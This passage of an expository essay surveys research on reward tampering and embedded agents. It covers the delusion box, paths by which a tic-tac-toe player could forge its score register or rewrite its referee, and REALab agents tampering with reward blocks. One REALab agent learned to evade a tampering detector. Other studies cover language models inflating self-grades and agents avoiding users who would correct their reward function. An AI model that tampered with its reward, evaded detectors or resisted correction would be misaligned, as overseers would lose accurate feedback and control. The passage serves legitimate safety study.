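Wyeth and Hutter test the variant in a very simple environment with no observations, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the last action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it receives falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. The proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting a string in which every second bit copies the bit before it. If someone chooses the other bits maliciously enough, the universal predictor keeps giving some of the copied bits a probability clearly below 1. Each of these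 predictions shrinks the probability of the whole sequence by that factor. Two hundred of them at 0.9, for example, leave a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this difficulty. The copying environment is one of its hypotheses and always fits, so the probability AIXI gives the true rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI's predictor therefore does not *dominate* the ordinary one, meaning that there is no constant c > 0 for which its probabilities are always at least c times the ordinary ones. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the ordinary predictor doesn't dominate the joint one either, but they haven't proved it.

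They also have a positive result for a rescaled predictor. The universal distribution's probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. If one rescales them at each step so that they add up to 1, the joint predictor's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in the class they consider, whatever the actions are, provided the percepts keep coming. That includes the copying environment, so the failure comes from the unnormalized predictor and not simply from including actions in the prediction. They think a similar result is unlikely for environments with an element of chance, but the question is open.

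The negative results are about the worst case. AIXI's actions come from a process more powerful than any of its hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose them. No computer program could generate the harmful sequences, and a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They also think highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier version whose hypotheses can include agents like itself. It avoids the problems in their paper, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

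These theorems are about prediction and have very little bearing on objectives. The reward is still part of the percept. The paper opens by observing that AIXI assumes its policy is safe from anything in the environment, but no theorem covers an environment that overwrites the agent's memory or changes how it computes reward, so the case against AIXI for those failures is still informal.

### Two attempts to put the whole agent in the world

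Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had gone much further. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then rewrite both. Next they have the environment carry out the agent's computations as well. With no outside computer left, there are no separate actions or observations, and the value of an agent becomes:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

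Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into πₜ. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest V among programs up to some maximum length.

Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. The agent begins as a patch of cells, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside the patch can destroy the heart, so a good starting patch will find ways to avoid them. u can also depend on the whole grid, for instance by counting every cell that is on.

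This helps with the tic-tac-toe question. One version of u could apply the state criterion to the nine cells, another could apply the history criterion, and a third could read the score register. All three are well defined, and they give different values in a *separating case*, a situation in which the game and its record do not match. The process whose states are boards has no separating cases.

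Yet u is not part of the world it scores. Orseau and Ring note that it belongs to the definition of V and that the agent need not represent it. Events on the grid can rewrite or destroy the agent, but they can't alter u. Like a training objective, u selects a program that may pursue u, something correlated with it, or nothing at all.

Another objection, from Soares, is that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the definition sheds little light on how an agent inside the world could learn about it. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is of much use. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls the approach a better fit for the real world than the traditional one, but warns that an agent which treats its future selves as ordinary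 parts of the environment can run into problems of self-reference. In one logical model, naively designed agents can reason themselves into putting off an important task forever.

The other attempt brings actions and percepts back. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's own behaviour as well as everything else. The agent's choice of action is an event inside the universe, so the agent treats it as evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each copy can infer that the other will choose as it does, and cooperate. The paper proves that the agents' predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among their hypotheses,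 and constructs a very broad set of hypotheses for which this holds.

The objective in this framework is much the same as AIXI's. On every turn the agent receives a percept that includes a reward between 0 and 1, and it maximizes the expected discounted sum of these rewards. A hypothesis may describe a universe in which the agent's actions affect the source of its rewards, but no hypothesis can change what the agent maximizes. Meulemans and colleagues list the safe modification of an agent's own goals as an open problem. Their agent predicts itself as part of the world, but its goal is still part of the problem's definition. Orseau and Ring, by contrast, let the goal be about any part of the world, including a record or the history behind it.

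### From the model to the running system

A trained tic-tac-toe player might have an objective about the score register, even though the model of the game has no action that alters the register and training searches for a good policy in that model.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people often have wishes about things they cannot affect, as a football fan watching at home does about the score. With that action missing from the board process, "X has won" and "the register reads 1" would have the same value under every policy, which gives no reason to think the player has one objective and not the other. The model also specifies only what training rewards, and the trained system may have picked up a different objective that scores equally well, as with the red doors in the maze.

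A running system may also be able to do things its model leaves out. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) that used a genetic search, a trial-and-error method loosely based on evolution, to design an oscillating circuit. The search used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A list of components and connections would probably not have included receiving radio signals as a possibility. The case shows that a search which scores physical devices can exploit physical effects its designers left out of their description. It doesn't show that a system will come to care about its substrate, because the circuit had no objective.

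One can defend the formalism by pointing out that every model leaves something out, and that this one describes a trained policy well wherever its channels hold. I think that is right as far as it goes, and for the game program we can say fairly exactly when they hold:

1. Each output of the player changes the board cells in the way the corresponding move prescribes, and nothing else changes them.
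2. The register receives the reward for the board that the cells decode to, and keeps it until the training update reads it.
3. The player's choice depends only on the decoded board and perhaps some random numbers, and the work of choosing has no effect on the game or the reward.
4. Only the training update changes the player's own code and table.

If these conditions hold and the cells start out as an empty board, the decoded boards and rewards follow one another with the same probabilities as in the Markov decision process, so the policy's average score in the machine equals its average score in the model. If some condition fails in a fraction ε of games, the two averages differ by at most ε, because the score for a game is between 0 and 1.

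The defence therefore works for predicting moves and scores, but it doesn't settle which objective the player has.

The bound is also reassuring only if ε is small for every policy the player might adopt. This is a reasonable assumption for the simple learner, because it can only output a free square and ε therefore depends almost entirely on the hardware. The assumption is less safe for a program like AlphaZero if, as ESRogs thought conceivable, some sequence of legal moves could crash the software. The model would not include the crash, even though its list of actions would include every move that led to it. For a player that can write to files or change its own memory, ε depends on what the player chooses to do.

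## Arguments that a reward maximizer would alter the record

A player that can write to its own score register could raise its score without winning, but it would need a reason to. The best-developed arguments that it would have a reason start with an agent that maximizes the reward it observes. In the tic-tac-toe program, such an agent acts to get the highest possible number from the score register.

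### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gave such an agent, modelled on AIXI, an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program. The box runs this program on whatever the environment sends back and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves everything unaltered.

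Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Programming the box to return a constant 1 is worth at least p. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, once

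p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For a player that wins 80% of its games, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A better player has to be more certain that the box exists, because it has less to gain. But the threshold is below 1 for any player that sometimes fails to win. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration will make p as high as necessary. They call their results "statements" and "arguments", and don't claim to have proved all of them.

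They also consider an agent whose utility is 1 when it reaches a goal, halved for every step it takes. The goal is a condition on what the agent observes, such as seeing three crosses in a line. If the box can show a won board after one step and an honest win takes three, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2^(1−3), or a quarter. So an agent can satisfy a goal that seems to be about the game by showing itself a picture of a won board. An agent that wants to predict its observations also uses the box, to feed itself a predictable sequence. Of their agents, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the part of the world it can learn most from.

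Next they let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can only replace that code with a program that always gets a reward of 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its code. It has already set its reward to the maximum, so it can lose reward only if its code is replaced. By this reasoning, a player that had forged its score might go on to protect the machine that stores the score.

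### Tracing the paths to reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines which parts of a more ordinary reward process an agent would have reason to change. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A square node is a decision, a diamond is a reward the agent tries to maximize, and a circle is anything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

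An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. On a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee that the agent has the goal, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

For the tic-tac-toe program, the decision is the player's output and the reward is the number that the training update reads from the score register. In ordinary play, one path connects them:

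output → move routine → board cells → referee → score register

A player that can change the machine's memory has at least four more paths, none of which includes a legal move:

- Output → board cells → referee → score register. The player writes a 1 in a cell without using the move routine.
- Output → address of the board → referee → score register. The player leaves the cells alone and makes the referee read a copy of an earlier, won board.
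- Output → referee's code → score register. The player rewrites the referee so that it returns a win for every board.
- Output → score register. The player waits for the referee to finish and then writes a 1.

Rewriting the referee is *reward function tampering*, which means improperly changing the implemented function that computes reward. Everitt and colleagues include changes to the function's output, so writing to the register also counts. One of their examples is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that always gives maximum reward. Overwriting the cells or changing the address is *reward input tampering*, which means improperly changing the information that the reward function receives about the task. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and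 stops driving.

The diagram also shows what the player has no reason to change. The display has no arrow to the score register, so a reward maximizer gains nothing by altering the picture on the screen. (It would gain something if a person typed in the score after looking at the screen.)

If "the game" means the position that legal moves have produced, it has no arrow to the reward either. Legal moves affect both that position and the cells, but the referee reads only the cells. This kind of player therefore makes legal moves only as a way to change the cells.

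A player could also win by damaging the ability of O's program to choose good squares. Its moves would all be legal and every record would be correct. This isn't reward tampering, and an objective purely about the game could also favour it, as with Minsky's chess-playing machinery.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward at each step:

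R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

The numbers start with the wrong signs, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. If the agent visits a square representing the user, the user sets Θ_diamond to +1 and Θ_rock to −1, as intended. Each number also has its own square, and standing on it flips the number's sign. The designers intend the agent not to bypass the user or visit the squares that hold the numbers.

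Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and one rock. If it visits the user, it does best by bringing only the diamond, which earns a reward of 1 per step. If it avoids the user and flips Θ_diamond, both numbers are +1, and bringing both objects earns 2 per step. Under the intended formula, that result is worth 1 − 1 = 0. A standard agent that acts optimally therefore makes both numbers positive and collects everything.

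In another version, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area, and the agent sees only four squares at a time. When the agent stands on one particular square, it can add a fake diamond to its view. The fake diamond stays in place in the view as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The plan that yields the most reward is to fill all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area.

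### Why tampering depends on what the designers intended

Everitt and colleagues conclude that one cannot identify reward function tampering in a standard Markov decision process. Described only as a decision process, the rocks-and-diamonds grid contains squares that change what other objects are worth. Many ordinary video games have such squares, and stepping on them is good play. In the grid, stepping on them is tampering because the designers interpret two of the squares as the reward function and intended the agent to stay off them. Another designer could specify the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and regard the same behaviour as a clever solution.

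The tic-tac-toe program has the same problem if we describe it as a process whose states are patterns of memory. A legal move in the bottom right and a forgery both change the ninth cell from 00 to 01. The model includes the probabilities and rewards for both, but it doesn't identify which one is a move.

Inputs raise a similar difficulty. In Soares's example, an agent puts a photograph in front of a camera. This changes how the camera's image relates to the features of the room that matter for the task, but the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it. Likewise, a referee that reads forged cells reads them correctly. We can call its input misleading only if we have already distinguished the game from the cells.

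So a program could have access to every transition probability and reward in the machine and still be unable to determine where the game ends and the record begins. Designers have to supply that line, for instance by adopting the history criterion and listing the physical events that count as moves. Once they have specified what counts as a move, whether a move produced a particular cross is a factual question. But a task-scoped objective is still well defined only relative to an interpretation that the decision process doesn't contain.

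### Judging futures by the current reward function

One remedy concerns how an agent evaluates its plans. A standard agent at time k scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in place by then:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

Here S is the state and Θ specifies the reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that a program able to rewrite itself should score them all with its present function:

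R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Suppose a player of this kind considers rewriting the referee to return a win for every board. It simulates the result, applies the current referee to the simulated board, finds that O has won, and scores the plan at 0. Writing a 1 to the register also fails, because the current referee doesn't read the register.

With this remedy, however, an agent that takes into account that users will later correct its reward function has reason to prevent the change, because its future self would pursue something else. In the grid, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function will never change. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or flip the numbers, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

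These results depend on assumptions:

1. The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. It carries no information about how the world will change.
3. It scores states of the world and gives no reward for having a particular reward function.

The agent that ignores future corrections needs only privacy and the condition about what the function scores. Even privacy can fail, since an agent might, for example, change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

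The assumption also fails in the tic-tac-toe program, because the referee's verdict ends the game. Suppose O is about to complete a line. X could disable the running referee and keep the game going long enough to complete a line as well. If today's referee checks for crosses first, it would score the final board as a win for X. The programmer could satisfy the assumption by having a separate routine end the game, but X would then have the same reason to disable that routine.

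Other designs have the agent learn the reward function. In direct learning, the agent treats the user's intentions as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about them. The designers must specify how the evidence relates to the intentions, because the agent never observes the intended reward and can't learn the relation from data. In a counterfactual design, the agent maximizes the reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal regarding the corrections is to make them more informative, although it might do so by interrogating the user forcefully. These designs seem less important for games, where the designers know the rules in advance.

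None of this protects the function's input. If the player simulates a future in which it has overwritten the cells with three crosses, the current referee reads the simulated cells and returns a win.

### Rewards based on beliefs

A reward function could instead depend on everything the agent has done and observed. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function of this kind exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward only that policy. They admit that it would then usually be easier to write the policy directly. In tic-tac-toe, the function could check a log of the moves, as long as the player couldn't alter the log.

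Bill Hibbard's proposal is to base reward on what the agent believes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. He compares this with caring about his dogs while they are out of sight in the kitchen. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting, and he judges how they are doing from that belief. If utility depends on a single yes-or-no fact s, and h is the history of actions and observations, it becomes:

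u = P(s is true | h) × u(true) + P(s is false | h) × u(false)

Let s be the statement "X won by legal moves", worth 1 if true and 0 if false. Utility is then the probability that s is true. If the player sees three crosses in a line and has no reason to suspect tampering, that probability might be 0.99. If the player wrote one of the crosses into memory itself, an accurate model accounts for that action, and the probability stays near 0 whatever the cells contain. This is why Hibbard insists that the agent must infer its model from its actions as well as its observations. He bases his argument on two worked examples and says he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

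Hibbard puts chess among the environments that designers know completely, so they can write both the model and the utility function in advance. This is true of chess as a formal game. But a player that can access its own memory is also acting in a computer, an environment that designers know only partly. In such environments, designers can only describe what they care about and hope that something in the learned model matches the description. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the same idea, acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

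Everitt and colleagues add two conditions. First, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One predictive model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so replacing one model with the other without changing the function would reverse what the agent pursues. Second, the beliefs must contain the task variable, but a model trained to predict observations stores only information that helps it predict. In the grid, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so the diamonds' real positions affect what it may see later, and storing them helps the model predict.

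If someone forges the cells of a tic-tac-toe machine, the display, the legal squares, O's replies and the score will all follow from the forged cells. Nothing the player observes will depend on the position that legal play had reached, unless somebody later checks a log of the moves. Training on those observations would therefore do little to make a model represent that position.

The table shows which acts would appeal to players with different objectives after a lost game, before the training update reads the register. It applies if the players' beliefs are accurate and both belief-based players also judge the future by their current function, a combination that Everitt and colleagues recommend.

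| Act | Maximizes the number in the register | Applies the current referee to whatever input it would receive | Believes that X won by legal moves | Believes that the cells show three crosses in a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1 to the register | Gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Rewrite the referee | Gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Make the referee read an old, won board | Gain | Gain | No gain | No gain |
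| Overwrite the cells | Gain | Gain | No gain | Gain |

The belief-based players differ only in what their reward functions are about. The player whose function is about the cells isn't deceived when it overwrites them, because afterwards the cells do show three crosses in a line. The remedies can keep an agent pursuing what its reward function specifies, but they can't turn a function about the record into one about the game.

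### Blocks that store the reward

The first tampering experiments that used neural-network agents date from 2020. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world, built at DeepMind, in which the agent can pick up and move its own reward record. The record stores a number as the distance between two blocks along one axis. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every reading from then on. The experimenters judge the agent by its true return, which they calculate from the state of the simulation and never show to the agent.

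In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on the main task, where small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers classified an episode as tampering if the number written to the blocks and the number read from them ever differed by more than 10.

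| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true reward, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

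The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The approval agents received a score for each action that already took its long-term consequences into account, and they maximized only the next score. They had no reason to go looking for a block, but they tampered when they came across one. (Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly.)

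In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, performs one, and asks for a score for the other. Suppose moving a block adds 50 to the reading. An ordinary approval agent credits the 50 to the action that moved the block, whereas a decoupled agent credits it to whichever action it asked about, so on average no action benefits. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. In the experiment, the approval scores came from a network trained in advance on the true rewards, which a real supervisor might find hard to match.

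The detector was another neural network, trained on examples to recognize tampering. When Uesato and colleagues tested it on a standard agent it hadn't seen before, it detected all the tampering. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The agent trained without the blocks still tampered in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain, presumably because it sometimes bumped into them. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working, so they compare each agent with a baseline. They also had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering when the blocks were too far away. This fits Shah's argument that a trial-and-error learner gets good only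 at what it has had a chance to practise.

### Later tests on language models

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies models that grade their own work. "Wireheading" is an older name for tampering with one's own reward. Africa and Ting first prove a simple version of the argument for tampering. Suppose one action is always available and always produces an observed reward of 1, while honest work produces at most r < 1 on average. Tampering is then better by at least 1 − r in every state, however much the agent cares about the future.

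In one study, researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the model graded its own work and that grade was its reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the third, the reward came from the outside measure and the model gave no grade. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. In the third condition, quality reached about 0.20.

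For summaries, the self-awarded grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on average when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So ordinary overconfidence could account for more than half of the inflation. Mistral learned to do arithmetic with an accuracy of 0.75 and also inflated its grades, which shows that a model can tamper and still learn its task.

The experiment has limited relevance to the tic-tac-toe player. The designers provided giving a grade of 1 as one of the outputs, so the models didn't have to discover a route to the reward or work out how their training operated. The experiment shows that training reinforces direct control of the reward when that control is available. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might behave differently.

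In a more demanding test from 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of cases, though nobody had trained them to do so. Further training against gaming did not eliminate this behavior. The review treats the result as weak positive evidence, because the artificial series of tasks may not resemble anything that arises naturally.

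*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes another test in which the task and the recorded score conflict. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, gives coding agents a specification and a set of tests that contradict it, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule. The specification corresponds to the game, and the test results correspond to the score register.

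### Reward maximizers and trained systems

All the theoretical arguments assume an agent that maximizes observed reward. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for anything that does so, and they say they are concerned only with the training objective. The learned objective may differ, so the arguments apply to a trained tic-tac-toe player only if it seeks a high number in the score register. Whether training tends to produce such players is a separate question.

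Even the training process can be hard to describe as maximizing something. Uesato and colleagues point out that it may not be clear from a learning algorithm's code which function it optimizes, if any. For example, their Q-learning agent includes a statistical correction because it requests feedback on some actions more often than others. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19% of episodes, although the agent was learning from the same feedback.

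The REALab results also don't show which objective the agents learned. An agent that carries blocks may be pursuing a high reading, or it may have learned to carry blocks because this coincided with high readings in training. Both would produce the same tampering rate. Experimenters could distinguish between them by stopping training, changing the blocks so that carrying them no longer raised the reading, and checking whether the agent still picked them up.

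## Planning with fixed rules and planning with a learned model

A player can forge a record on purpose only if it can predict what the forgery would achieve. A player that plans ahead makes such predictions using a model of what follows each action. The model may be a *rules engine*, hand-written code that returns the legal moves in a position, the position after each move, and the result when the game ends. Or it may be a *learned world model*, a predictor fitted to data from play. The choice of model affects which plans the player can consider.

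### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero combines a rules engine with a neural network. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, the network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. To choose a move in training, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which has four steps:

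1. Starting from the current position, the search picks a move that has done well so far, that the network considers likely, or that it has rarely tried.
2. The rules engine applies the move and returns the next position. The search repeats these two steps until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated.
3. If the game is over there, the rules engine supplies the result. Otherwise the network supplies v and the move probabilities, and the position joins the tree.
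4. The search includes this value in the running average for every move on the path, reversing it for the opponent's moves.

A later program, MuZero, uses nearly the same search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give its rule for picking moves, which in a small search is very close to this:

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

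Q is the move's average value so far, from 0 to 1, and P is the network's probability for it. The search has tried this move n times and all the moves from this position N times in total. Suppose a tic-tac-toe position has five free squares, each with P = 0.2, and N is 16. A square tried seven times with an average value of 0.9 scores 1.025. A square tried only once, with a value of 0.6, scores 1.1, so the search tries it next.

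After the simulations, the program plays a move in proportion to how often the search tried it. At the end of each training game, it adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), π is the list of move probabilities from the search, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The network therefore learns to predict results and to imitate the search.

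The tree starts from the current board, and the rules engine produces every other position by applying a legal move, so the tree contains only positions that legal play can reach. In chess, the network's output covers 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero. None of the 4,672 is an instruction to write to memory. From the tic-tac-toe position with five free squares, there are at most 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 sequences of moves. None of them includes "put a 1 in the score register", so the search can't consider that plan.

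This limits what the search can consider, but the search program still affects the machine. Each simulation can add a position to the tree, which is stored in separate memory from the official board. Searching also takes time and heats the processor. None of these effects appear in what the rules engine returns, so the program could run out of memory and crash during a game that its tree showed it winning. If a programming error made the tree share memory with the official board, the program would alter the real game whenever it looked ahead, without any plan to do so.

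### Intended and implemented rules

A rules engine is a program, and the rules its code follows (the *implemented rules*) may differ from the rules its designers had in mind (the *intended rules*). Some differences are deliberate. Silver and colleagues ended very long games of chess and shogi and scored them as draws. Their chess code also made the third repetition of a position an automatic draw, which under the official rules a player has to claim. A player in a lost position could drag the game out to the length limit to get a draw, and this would be good play under the implemented rules.

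Bugs can make the difference much larger. Suppose the tic-tac-toe referee wrongly counts the top-left, top-middle and right-middle squares as a line. A search that uses the same code will treat that pattern as a win and favor moves that lead to it, even though every position in its tree is legal. A search with a correct engine will miss this way to win.

In the console game Super Mario World, ordinary moves can make the console run new code. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) explains one way to do this. The player first controls where moving objects stand or disappear, then uses a glitch to create a type of object that the game never uses. When the game tries to run that object's routine, it reads from the wrong place and jumps to memory that the player has prepared through the positions of other objects. From there the console jumps to the registers that hold controller input and runs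 the button presses as program code. The preparation takes about 100 seconds. With eight controllers, Masterjun could then enter 48 bytes per frame, or about 2.9 kilobytes per second. Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014) reports that this was enough to build versions of two other games inside Super Mario World, on a real console with an unmodified cartridge.

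A related exploit skips to the end of the game. According to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015), the player uses turtle shells to fill a table of objects' horizontal positions with chosen values, and the game then executes the table as code. The code changes the stored number for the game's mode from hexadecimal 14 (ordinary play) to 1C (partway through the credits). A player called Jeffw356 discovered this on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit, Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* reports that another player, SethBling, later did it on the original hardware, finishing in just under six minutes.

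Everitt and colleagues list the bug as a partly real case of reward function tampering, because a capable agent could perhaps use it to maximize its score directly. Each button press is allowed, but together the presses change the substrate, meaning the hardware and low-level software that the game runs on.

It is less clear whether the player has completed the game. TASVideos, a site for runs that people construct frame by frame, counts the jump to the credits as completion. Its judge feos, comparing Masterjun's run with the record run that uses the same exploit, wrote that the record run completes the game as fast as possible. That amounts to a state criterion, because it requires only that the credits appear. A history criterion excludes the run only if it requires the moves to lead to the credits under the intended rules. The condition that a realization map commute with the dynamics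 also has to refer to the intended rules to exclude the run, because the exploit can't violate it if "move" means whatever the console does in response to a button.

A planner with a perfect copy of the implemented game, including the table of positions, the mode number and the controller registers, would have the exploit somewhere in its search tree, but finding it would be hard. A hundred seconds is about 6,000 frames, and even two choices per frame would give 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ sequences, or roughly 10¹⁸⁰⁶. Most of the preparation doesn't raise the score, so the score would do little to guide the search toward the exploit. This supports ESRogs's guess that a Go program would need too much computation to stumble on an escape, at least if the search lacks the knowledge of the code that people used to find the exploit.

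A planner with only the intended rules would not find the exploit however long it searched, nor would it foresee the risk of triggering something similar by accident. In *Submission #10588*, a run from July 2026, IgorOliveira66X crashes Super Mario World on purpose. The intended rules contain no crashes, so the planner would predict that play continues. Even a planner with a perfect copy of the program would miss hardware faults unless it also modelled the chips.

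### Board games with a simulated body

The programs discussed so far make each move with a single output. In *Physically Embedded Planning Problems*, Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues (2020) instead had agents use simulated bodies to play tic-tac-toe, Go and the puzzle game Sokoban on simulated boards.

In their version of tic-tac-toe, a robot arm plays by touching squares, each of which has an invisible touch pad. When the arm touches a pad where a move is legal, ordinary game software registers the move and a piece appears, usually a little off centre. The software stores the game position as a variable, and a piece's exact place within its square doesn't affect the rest of the game.

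In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes one at a time through a maze onto target squares and may not pull them. In the physical version, the agent is a ball that rolls into the boxes, and its reward depends on getting the boxes onto the targets. Mirza and colleagues found the current Sokoban position by rounding each object's location to the nearest grid square, which is a simple realization map. When the ball and a box rounded to the same square, they kept the ball's previous square, so their map also used a little history.

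Under this map, the physics often produces changes in the game state that Sokoban's rules don't allow. Agents pushed two boxes at once, moved diagonally between boxes, or squeezed boxes past each other. In some situations an agent can free a box from a corner by rubbing against its side. Mirza and colleagues therefore built another version with pegs at the corners of the grid squares, which made diagonal movement practically impossible and pushing two boxes harder.

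The experiment compared three kinds of agent. The first trained on the reward alone. The second also received suggested next positions from a program that was already good at abstract Sokoban, and got extra reward for reaching them. The third received suggestions that were random but legal. The table shows how often each kind solved the hardest levels, which had four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid.

| Agent | Without pegs | With pegs |
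|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 62.9% | 9.4% |
| Random suggestions | 97.7% | 30.2% |
| Expert suggestions | 95.0% | 54.6% |

In abstract Sokoban, similar agents without a planner can solve more than 90% of the hardest levels. The pegs made the physical game much harder for every agent, presumably because they removed most of the shortcuts. With pegs, expert suggestions were clearly the best. Without pegs, they did slightly worse than random ones, perhaps because the expert's rules matched the physics less closely. The expert had only the intended rules, so it could never suggest a diagonal push.

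The board games were also hard to learn. In tic-tac-toe, an agent without suggestions needed about a million games to play convincingly, and expert suggestions cut this to about a fifth. In Go on a seven-by-seven board, the agent without suggestions won about one game in a thousand and didn't improve, while an agent with expert suggestions won about 60% of its games after about four million games.

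Mirza and colleagues put the word "cheat" in quotation marks when they describe the Sokoban shortcuts. The agents were rewarded for getting boxes onto targets, and they did so. The results therefore can't show whether the agents had learned an objective about Sokoban or one about boxes. They do show that the ways an agent can change a game depend on where the game is stored. In tic-tac-toe, the arm can change the position only by making a legal move, however it reaches the pad, but in Sokoban the boxes themselves are the record, so an agent can change it in any way the physics allows.

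### MuZero's learned model

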